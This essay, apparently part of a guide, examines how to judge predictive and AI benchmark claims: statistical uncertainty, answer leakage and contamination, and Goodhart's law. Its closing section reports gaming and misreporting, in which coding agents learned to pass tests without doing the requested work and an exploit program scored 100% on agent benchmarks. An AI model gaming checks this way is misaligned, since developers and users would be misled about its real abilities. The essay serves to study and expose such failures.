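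Many of these doubts would disappear if other researchers could run GPOMS. According to the paper, data and methods were available on a project website, but Lachanski and Pav did not have the algorithm, and they had been requesting it since 2012 without a meaningful reply. They therefore could not reproduce the original Calm series or find out how many alternatives had been tried before it. They also could not explain why the 49 tests used only 342,255 tweets, when they found 787,715 with mood content in the same period. About a tenth of the original tweets had also been deleted. They showed only that other reasonable measures of calmness do not work, which leaves a small chance that GPOMS detected something those measures missed.

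### Returns that were too good

Another way to check the result is to work out how much a trader would earn if it were true. If an index moved up or down by 1% every day, a trader who bet correctly on its direction 13 times out of 15 would gain an average of 0.73% a day. Over 250 trading days, the £25 million that the hedge fund planned to start with would grow to about £155 million before costs, a gain of about 520%. Hawtin expected 15% to 20%, so even he was not counting on accuracy close to the published figure.

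Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return minus that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. They are skeptical of studies that report a ratio above 3 from public data. Pav simulated trading with 86.7% accuracy and got a ratio above 8. Lachanski's estimate, after realistic trading costs, was above 5. The paper's accuracy was also the highest in a survey of several dozen attempts to predict markets from text. An extreme result can be right, but when it comes from 15 days, luck is a more likely explanation than a discovery that every other group missed.

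Derwent Capital's "Twitter Fund" opened in July 2011 and beat the market in its first month, according to BuzzFeed News' *Will Twitter Ever Be Able To Predict The Stock Market?*. It closed in early 2012. The company then tried selling mood data to other traders, and its assets eventually sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

The closure is weaker evidence against the study than it seems, because funds close for many reasons and there were rumours that this one had barely used Bollen's research. By then Bollen was claiming much less. He told BuzzFeed News, "We're still establishing that these effects actually exist."

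### How precise is a 30-question score?

Many AI benchmarks are not much larger than the stock market test. The mathematics competition AIME, for example, has 30 questions a year. A model that answers 24 correctly scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 63% to 90%. The interval narrows slowly as the test gets longer.

| Questions | 95% interval for a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 90% |
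| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Comparing two systems takes more questions still, because both scores contain random error. Suppose one system's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%, and each answers its own random set of questions. A tester who uses the usual 5% threshold and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many questions per system:

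(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as many questions. On a 30-question test, five percentage points is one and a half questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide by a researcher at Anthropic, recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the simplest formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p.

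That formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it can mislead when there are few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one.

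For 24 correct answers out of 30, the simple formula gives 66% to 94%, which is close to the Wilson interval. The two methods differ much more near the top of the scale. If a model answers all 30 correctly, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

All these intervals are calculated as if the questions were a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. Nobody chose AIME's questions that way, so the intervals are only a rough guide to how a model would do on other competition problems. They also account only for luck, so a score can have a narrow interval and still be misleading if the model has seen the answers or the test measures the wrong ability.

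### Running the same test again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small and medium-sized models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks. They report variation of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation of scores on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges from the lowest score to the highest.

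This was enough to change conclusions about which training methods worked. Several research groups had taken a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained it further and reported better results on AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested these models under the same conditions, the improvements fell within the range of scores that the original model produced from run to run. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Scores also vary with the computers used, and one model's score differed by up to 8% between five sets of machines.

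Running a test repeatedly reduces the random error from a model's answers, but not from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. With 30 such questions, the standard error is 9.1 points with one run and 5.8 with ten, and more runs can't bring it below 5.3. Averaging many runs is enough for a claim about only those 30 questions, but a claim about mathematical ability needs more questions.

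Miller also warns against making a model less random just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes how the model behaves and can make its average score too high or too low.

Newer models have the same problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for three repeated evaluations, each with eight answers per question. Qwen3-1.7B's average scores on AIME 2024 were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. Counting a question as solved if any of the eight answers was correct gave scores of 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7% on AIME 2026. Averaging over four competitions gave much steadier overall scores of 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

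Researchers who test a training method have to allow for luck in the training as well. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an experiment on getting models to reason in Greek, repeating the same training with different random numbers changed the results more than any of the tested improvements did. It would take about 11 training runs per method to detect the largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Few groups can afford that many runs with large models.

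Some benchmarks are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning from general rules that have exceptions, gave eight models 20 different random sets of questions. About 95% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between models and types of question, and about 5% came from the random draw. This check used the easy version of the test, but it shows that benchmark makers can measure stability instead of assuming it.

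### Questions that come in families

The formulas above also assume that each question is a separate test. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, much as one lucky series gave Calm five passes.

Miller measured this on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and the correct one, which accounts for questions sharing a passage, gave 1.34. The benchmark was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

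In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one selection to the next. When ten templates supplied ten variants each, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

The effect was much smaller for programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project had little in common. Forty tasks from only two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark. The number of separate sources in a benchmark is therefore worth checking, but a small number is not always a serious weakness.

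### Two systems on the same questions

Comparisons are more precise when both systems answer the same questions, as they usually do. If both find the same questions hard, a difficult test lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 450 questions instead of 900 for the comparison of 80% with 85%.

Using this advantage requires knowing how both systems did on each question. Suppose they score 80 and 85 out of 100. The higher-scoring system may have solved everything the other did and five more, so that all five disagreements favour it. If the systems were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same one about 6% of the time. But the higher-scoring system may instead have won 15 disagreements and lost 10, and equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 42%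 of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only if the developer publishes results for each question.

Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much this can matter. Galleon wins only one of three benchmarks, but that benchmark is the longest, with 5,000 questions, and Galleon's win is the only difference that chance does not easily explain. Dreadnought wins the other two by slightly larger margins, so it seems to be the better model if one compares only the scores.

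Counting wins also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. If two equally good models are tested on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark will show a difference significant at the 5% level. An announcement that highlights only that benchmark would be accurate but would give the reader no evidence about which model is better.

### How developers report uncertainty

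AI developers vary widely in how they measure and report test scores. Among the 21 reasoning models with developer-published AIME scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, some were scored by averaging 64 answers to each question and others by a single answer. Miller praises the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 models for including confidence intervals, but thinks the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because their calculation didn't account for the grouping of questions.

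Most comparisons on AIME 2025 used one attempt per question. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls such comparisons "questionable" on a test with only 30 questions. The report plots the spread of scores over many runs and warns that even two sets of five runs could give different results.

Academic publishing now encourages this too. The checklist for authors in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) lists error bars or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims, and a statement of what kind of variation the error bars cover. The kind of variation matters because an error bar based on repeated runs can be narrow even when the uncertainty from having only 30 questions is large.

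When an announcement gives only scores, a reader can still use the number of questions to estimate roughly whether a gap could be luck. GPT-6 Astra, for example, led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.9 points on OSWorld 2.0. If the two models had taken separate tests, a gap that size could easily be luck with 100 tasks each, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

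## Look for leaked answers

Even a very long test shows little about a system's ability if the system had access to the answers beforehand. Leakage occurs when a model receives information in development or testing that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. It is usually accidental, and readers can rarely spot it because the mistake is in the data or code rather than the paper's text.

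### How answers get into a test

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types of leakage in three groups.

Researchers may fail to keep the test data separate from the training data. Sometimes they have no test data at all, as in the film study, which scored its equation on the same 24 films it was fitted to. Sometimes the same case appears in both sets, or researchers choose their inputs or fill in missing values using all the data. The Twitter mood study made a similar mistake when it rescaled each day's score using data from later days.

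Leakage also occurs when the inputs give away the answer. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure, and its inputs included whether they took drugs for high blood pressure.

In the remaining types of leakage, the test cases differ from those the model would be used on. One study claimed that its model could predict mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested it on other images of the patients in the training data. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Earlier writers did not call this last mistake leakage, since it reveals no answers to the model, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in the same way.

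They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, using 22 reviews by other researchers. They updated their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, in May 2024. It covers 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of those papers.

The total depends on how strictly one counts. The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers, more than the published version, although it used fewer reviews. It included all 62 papers in a radiology review, while the running list includes 16. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the same researchers, suggests that the true number is far higher than 648. That is plausible, since most reviews check a paper's text but not its code. But the list includes only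 reviews that found errors, so it cannot show what share of all such research has leaks.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the research on civil war prediction themselves. Political scientists had long predicted civil wars with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. Several newer papers reported that complex machine-learning models did much better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search, 12 of which predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their code and data. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Yu Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019) were the only four of the 12 with errors, and also the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models.

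The first three papers report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The fourth reports accuracy, the share of cases predicted correctly.

| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Same model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
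|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In the first paper, more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values at all. A program filled the gaps using patterns from the training data and the outcomes of the test cases. It therefore gave wars values typical of wars and peaceful years values typical of peace. This leak helped the complex model, a random forest, more than it helped logistic regression, because a random forest combines many small decision trees and can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, which logistic regression cannot do.

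Two later papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Yu Wang, reused the filled-in training data from the first paper. Wang's paper was a critique of the first paper, but neither it nor another published critique identified the leak.

Kaufman and colleagues' inputs included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress. Their baseline, always predicting peace, was also weak. It was right 86.1% of the time, while predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time. None of the corrected models beat the 97.5%.

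The correction removes the evidence for the claim that complex models predict civil wars much better than simple ones. But the corrected scores are not good estimates of how predictable civil wars are. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that the first paper's test data has too many gaps to be a good basis for any score.

### What a leaked question adds to a score

The most common concern about leakage in language models is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or their answers. Developers train these models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

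*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text meant for training models and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A question in the collection does not always affect a model's score, because developers can remove it before training, and a model may learn little from text that appears only once.

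*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes how the developers removed benchmark questions from the training data. A program looked for documents that shared a run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with a benchmark question, scored the overlap, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. Matches were rare, but the program could not find paraphrased or translated questions. The developers also cleaned the data only for the 18 benchmarks in their report, so it may still contain questions from other benchmarks that people later run on the models.

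The effect of contamination on a score is easy to calculate if we know how much leaked. Suppose a fifth of the questions did, and the model answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest. The reported score is then:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%

If the leaked questions are about as hard as the others, the score is 7 points too high, which is the leaked share multiplied by the gap between the two accuracies (0.2 × 35). A stronger model that answers 90% of the other questions correctly would gain only one point from the leak. Contamination therefore helps weak models most and can change a ranking. A rival with no leaked questions and a true accuracy of 65% would score two points lower than the first model, even though it is better.

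### Three ways to detect contamination

If a model has learned the answers to particular questions, changing the questions should lower its score. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

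Contamination would explain these drops, but so would harder tasks. Separating these explanations would require testing both versions on people or models that had seen neither. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) has the same problem. It rewrote 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly, and six models' scores fell by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Its scan of a larger sample had found more contamination in those subjects. But that sample had only about nine questions per subject, and exact wording may matter more in law.

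Another method is to compare a model's accuracy on questions about events before and after its cut-off date, when its training data ends. Jackson Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, did this with 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. He gave GPT-5.6 Luna only each company's stock symbol and the dates, and asked whether the company's shares would do better than the market. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its cut-off and 53.3% for later ones.

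There were only 137 later announcements, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. The 59.2% is stronger evidence of leaked answers, because the model had no news to reason from. Over all the announcements, it was right 57.9% of the time, while trading agents that could read the news were right at most 54.5%.

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model that reproduces the test word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked for this in four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question and its official answer, and neither was in the input.

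| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test.

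The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. This correction is too harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. In the worked example, it would lower the score from 67% to 48%, when the true figure is 60%. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is almost useless as a measure of how well it programs. The detected leaks therefore added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, and probably less.

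The matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests and different official solutions, and by this rule only 6.1% of it leaked to ERNIE.

Researchers can also check for leaked answers by questioning a model, even if they can only use it through a company's service. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in that programming benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI does not give the share of tasks affected, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to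 do the same.

Tests for less exact forms of recall need a comparison with material outside the benchmark. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for material outside the benchmark. Much of the 76% could therefore come from good guessing.

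### Events the model may have read about

Forecasting ability is especially hard to test because the answers become news. The cleanest method is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take years. So researchers often use backtesting, in which a model predicts past events as if it were an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how backtesting can go wrong even when researchers are careful.

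The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher collecting settled questions in 2025 could include this one only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. By the formula above, a model that gets 70% of the other questions right would gain about one percentage point at the first rate and three at the second. These small gains could change the result of a close comparison with human forecasters.

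Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines apply date limits unreliably. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

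Cut-off dates are unreliable too. Developers publish them to warn users that information may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. GPT-4o's stated cut-off was October 2023, but when researchers told it that the date was November, it correctly said that presidents Biden and Xi had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date instead, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off.

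A claim that a model matches human forecasters also needs a check that the model couldn't see their forecasts. Many test questions come from websites where people publish forecasts, sometimes for years before the outcome, and a model with access to those forecasts can match the humans by copying them.

Economists face the same problem when they use models to interpret documents. A model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank may predict rising inflation because its training data includes articles from 2022. With quarterly figures, it is hard to tell whether a model inferred its prediction from the document or remembered the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a single year has too few varied outcomes to test whether a model recalls individual quarters.

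### Profits that shrink after the cut-off

Share prices provide far more outcomes. In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If a researcher showed it the original headline and it predicted a rise, that would not be evidence of skill.

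Gao and colleagues repeated the question for many companies and dates, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They measured recall as the total probability of "up" and "down". Average recall was well above zero for years in the training data and fell almost to zero right after the cut-off in December 2023.

They then had the model judge news headlines. For the years before the cut-off, a judgement one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Where recall was one standard deviation above average, this difference was 0.067 percentage points larger, an increase of about a third. The headlines therefore seemed most informative where the model was most likely to have the outcome in its training data. This link disappeared in 2024, but that adds little evidence because recall was by then so low that it hardly varied.

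In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents that used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' results in a period before that date, the middle two quarters of 2021, with a period after it, the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

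The paper describes the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", but on these figures the agents kept between 28% and 50% of them. Two periods with similar market returns can also differ in many other ways, such as which companies did well. The researchers got better evidence by changing the inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, so most did not depend on the information the agents were supposed to be analysing.

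Wang tested for recall by hiding company names. Before the cut-off, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per earnings announcement with the names and 0.01% without them. After the cut-off, the agent with the names lost 0.26% per announcement. For the other three models in this comparison, having the names changed the return by no more than 0.07 percentage points in either period. Recall was a serious problem for one agent, but the study does not show that it affects all of them.

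Hiding names is an imperfect test, since a company's name is also useful for legitimate reasons. In a second experiment, Wang's agents decided whether to buy shares that had fallen after bad news. They often chose better when they had the names, and for the main agents the improvement was no smaller after the cut-off, so recalling the outcome cannot fully explain it. Hiding names can also fail to prevent recall. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) reports that models can work out the company and the date from very little context, and that they still use later information when told to ignore it.

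### Where leaks mattered less

Some scores hold up well. Even when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied the harsh rule of marking answers to leaked questions wrong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average fell by only 1.5 points and Hy3-preview's by 1.3. Kimi and DeepSeek both still solved more than 60% of the altered programming tasks, and Kimi stayed ahead.

Models can also find real information about the future in old text. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) used model versions with fixed cut-off dates. Information that the models drew from text before the cut-off was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured. The models could not have read about those returns, which came after the cut-off, but the association does not show that trading on the information would have been profitable.

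Information about the future does not always help a model, either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a study in which a model's general knowledge of a company distracted it more than hindsight helped. In another study it describes, training forecasting models on future data did not reliably improve their predictions.

Some researchers argue that contamination matters less for long, open-ended tasks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by remembering one letter, but a large programming task takes many steps and has many acceptable solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared AI agents' solutions to such tasks with the official ones and found that even solutions that passed the tests were not copies. On two similarity measures where 1 means identical, Claude Opus 4.7's solutions scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4's scored 0.08 and 0.14.

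*ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers. When agents had to guess the results without running code, they were right less than 9% of the time. The papers' results still had to be hidden from them, because some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher when they could copy the numbers.

These studies rule out large-scale copying, but an agent can write its own solution and still benefit from one remembered detail. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and the software version that introduced it.

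*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a similar pattern in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor's did in one. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules might be guessable. For example, one task asked for music in the style of Bach, and Kimi's output included the vocal ranges that the tests checked, which a model could partly infer from books on harmony. Contamination is less useful on longer tasks, but the added length offers little protection if the score depends on a detail that the task doesn't state.

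### Drawing the timeline

A reader can look for leaks in a particular claim by putting the data, training, tuning and testing in date order and marking every point where an answer could have reached the system. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through a model's inputs from leaks through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The timeline should cover both, because cleaning up the inputs doesn't remove answers the model has already learned.

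Suppose a developer reports that its model fixes 69% of 400 real software bugs.

| Date | Event | How an answer could cross |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 – December 2025 | Programmers fix the bugs and publish their solutions | – |
| June 2025 | The web data for training ends | The model trains on solutions published before this date |
| September 2025 | The developer buys extra programming exercises | The supplier may have copied some of the 400 bugs |
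| January 2026 | The developer tries 12 sets of instructions on the benchmark and keeps the best | Test scores influence the choice |
| March 2026 | The model takes the final test with web access | The model can look up the solutions |

1. Find out when each answer first became public. For a private benchmark, find out who had access to it.
2. Mark the end of the training data, including any later training. If the developer does not say, use the model's release date.
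3. Mark every decision that the developer made after seeing test scores.
4. List what the model could open during the test, such as websites, files and the project's later history.
5. Close the crossings that can be closed. Here the developer could turn off web access and choose the instructions using other bugs.
6. Compare scores on either side of the crossings that remain.

For the last step, suppose the model fixes 72% of the 300 bugs with solutions published before June 2025 and 60% of the 100 with later solutions. If it were equally good at both groups, a gap of at least 12 points would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Before attributing the gap to contamination, the developer should test an older model, trained before any of the solutions existed, on both groups. If that model also does about 12 points worse on the later bugs, they are probably just harder.

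## Check whether the measure has changed or been gamed

A test that starts out sound, with no leaked answers, can still become a worse measure over time. The system that produces the data may change, as Google's search did when it began suggesting extra searches to people with colds. People may also notice that a number matters and start working to raise it without improving what it measures. Both happened on Twitter, and both now happen to AI benchmarks.

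### Fake trends on Twitter

Twitter showed its users a list of trends, the words and slogans that were suddenly popular in their country or worldwide, and sold some places on the list to advertisers. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how other people got slogans onto the list without paying Twitter. Someone who controlled many accounts had them all post a slogan at about the same time, then deleted the posts within minutes. The slogan could still trend because the program that compiled the list did not check whether the posts still existed.

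The deletions also hid the attack. Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords the attackers had obtained, and they had little chance to notice the posts before they were deleted. The researchers signed up their own account for a scheme that offered free followers, and the attackers used the account to post 563 tweets over six months.

Elmas and colleagues searched for past attacks in an archive that held 1% of all tweets and recorded deletions. In Turkey the attack tweets were easy to recognise because they were strings of dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The researchers found more than 19,000 fake trends and more than 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. Fake trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish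 Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that attackers used the same accounts repeatedly.

Some of the slogans were political. Before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election in 2019, an attack made a slogan for one of the candidates trend, and popular users then adopted it. A researcher counting mentions of the slogan a week later would have found mostly tweets by real people, because the attackers had deleted theirs. Removing bots from the data would not have corrected the count, since the attack had changed what real people talked about.

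The earliest attack of this kind that the researchers found was in June 2015, so these attacks cannot explain why the election forecasts of 2009 to 2013 failed. Cruder manipulation already existed, including the smear campaign against Martha Coakley in 2010. Still, even if a tweet count had worked in 2010, the same method would have been less trustworthy a few years later.

### Studies that outsiders can no longer repeat

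Critics could test the early Twitter studies because they could get tweets. Jungherr and colleagues had collected their own during the German campaign, and Lachanski and Pav bought theirs from Twitter. Getting tweets became much harder after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

In February 2023, Twitter told researchers it would end free access to a tool that had given them about 10 million tweets a month (The Japan Times, 2023). *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the new price as $5,000 a month for one million tweets. At that rate, collecting as many tweets as Jahanbakhsh and Moon used for the 2012 presidential election would take 32 months and cost $160,000.

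The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the changes, according to the journalism review CJR. Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers* reports that 30 projects were cancelled, 47 stalled, and 27 researchers moved to other platforms. One group lost access while still collecting data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements by a data field that named the app used to post each tweet, and Twitter withdrew that field too.

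Older studies are also hard to recheck. Researchers commonly published only the ID numbers of the tweets they used, according to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), so anyone repeating the work had to download the text again. Tweets disappear when users delete them or Twitter closes an account, so someone who studies abuse with old tweets may end up measuring how well Twitter removed it. Keeping a private copy was risky because Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing data, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025).

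The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. But the platforms screen applicants, who must be studying systemic risks to the EU. A test of whether tweets predict share prices might not qualify. In a survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, most respondents who had applied to a platform had been refused or had received no answer. The 180 respondents were volunteers, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

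### When a benchmark becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that achievement tests can show what pupils know if teachers aim at general competence, but become less informative when teachers teach to the test.

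AI developers have strong reasons to train their models to score well on benchmarks, because customers and investors compare models by their scores. A developer might buy thousands of training exercises in the same format as a popular benchmark. The model would probably improve at the underlying skill, but it would improve more at that format, so its score would exaggerate the gain. This can happen even if no test questions leak. A reader can check for it by seeing whether the model has also improved on a newer or less well-known test of the same ability.

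Models can also game a test more directly. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when an automatic check passes, but a program can pass the check without doing the job. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned during training to pass tests without making the requested change.

### Credit for doing nothing

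*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, the scoring could mark failed work as correct or good work as wrong. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or could not pass even with it.

One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, tests agents on customer service for an airline. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent passes if it leaves the records as they were. An agent that never does anything therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. It is reasonable to include impossible tasks, since a good agent should refuse them, but the benchmark needed the do-nothing score as a baseline.

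Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark without solving any task. A third benchmark tested programs on too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reports that a program built to exploit weaknesses in scoring got 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks.

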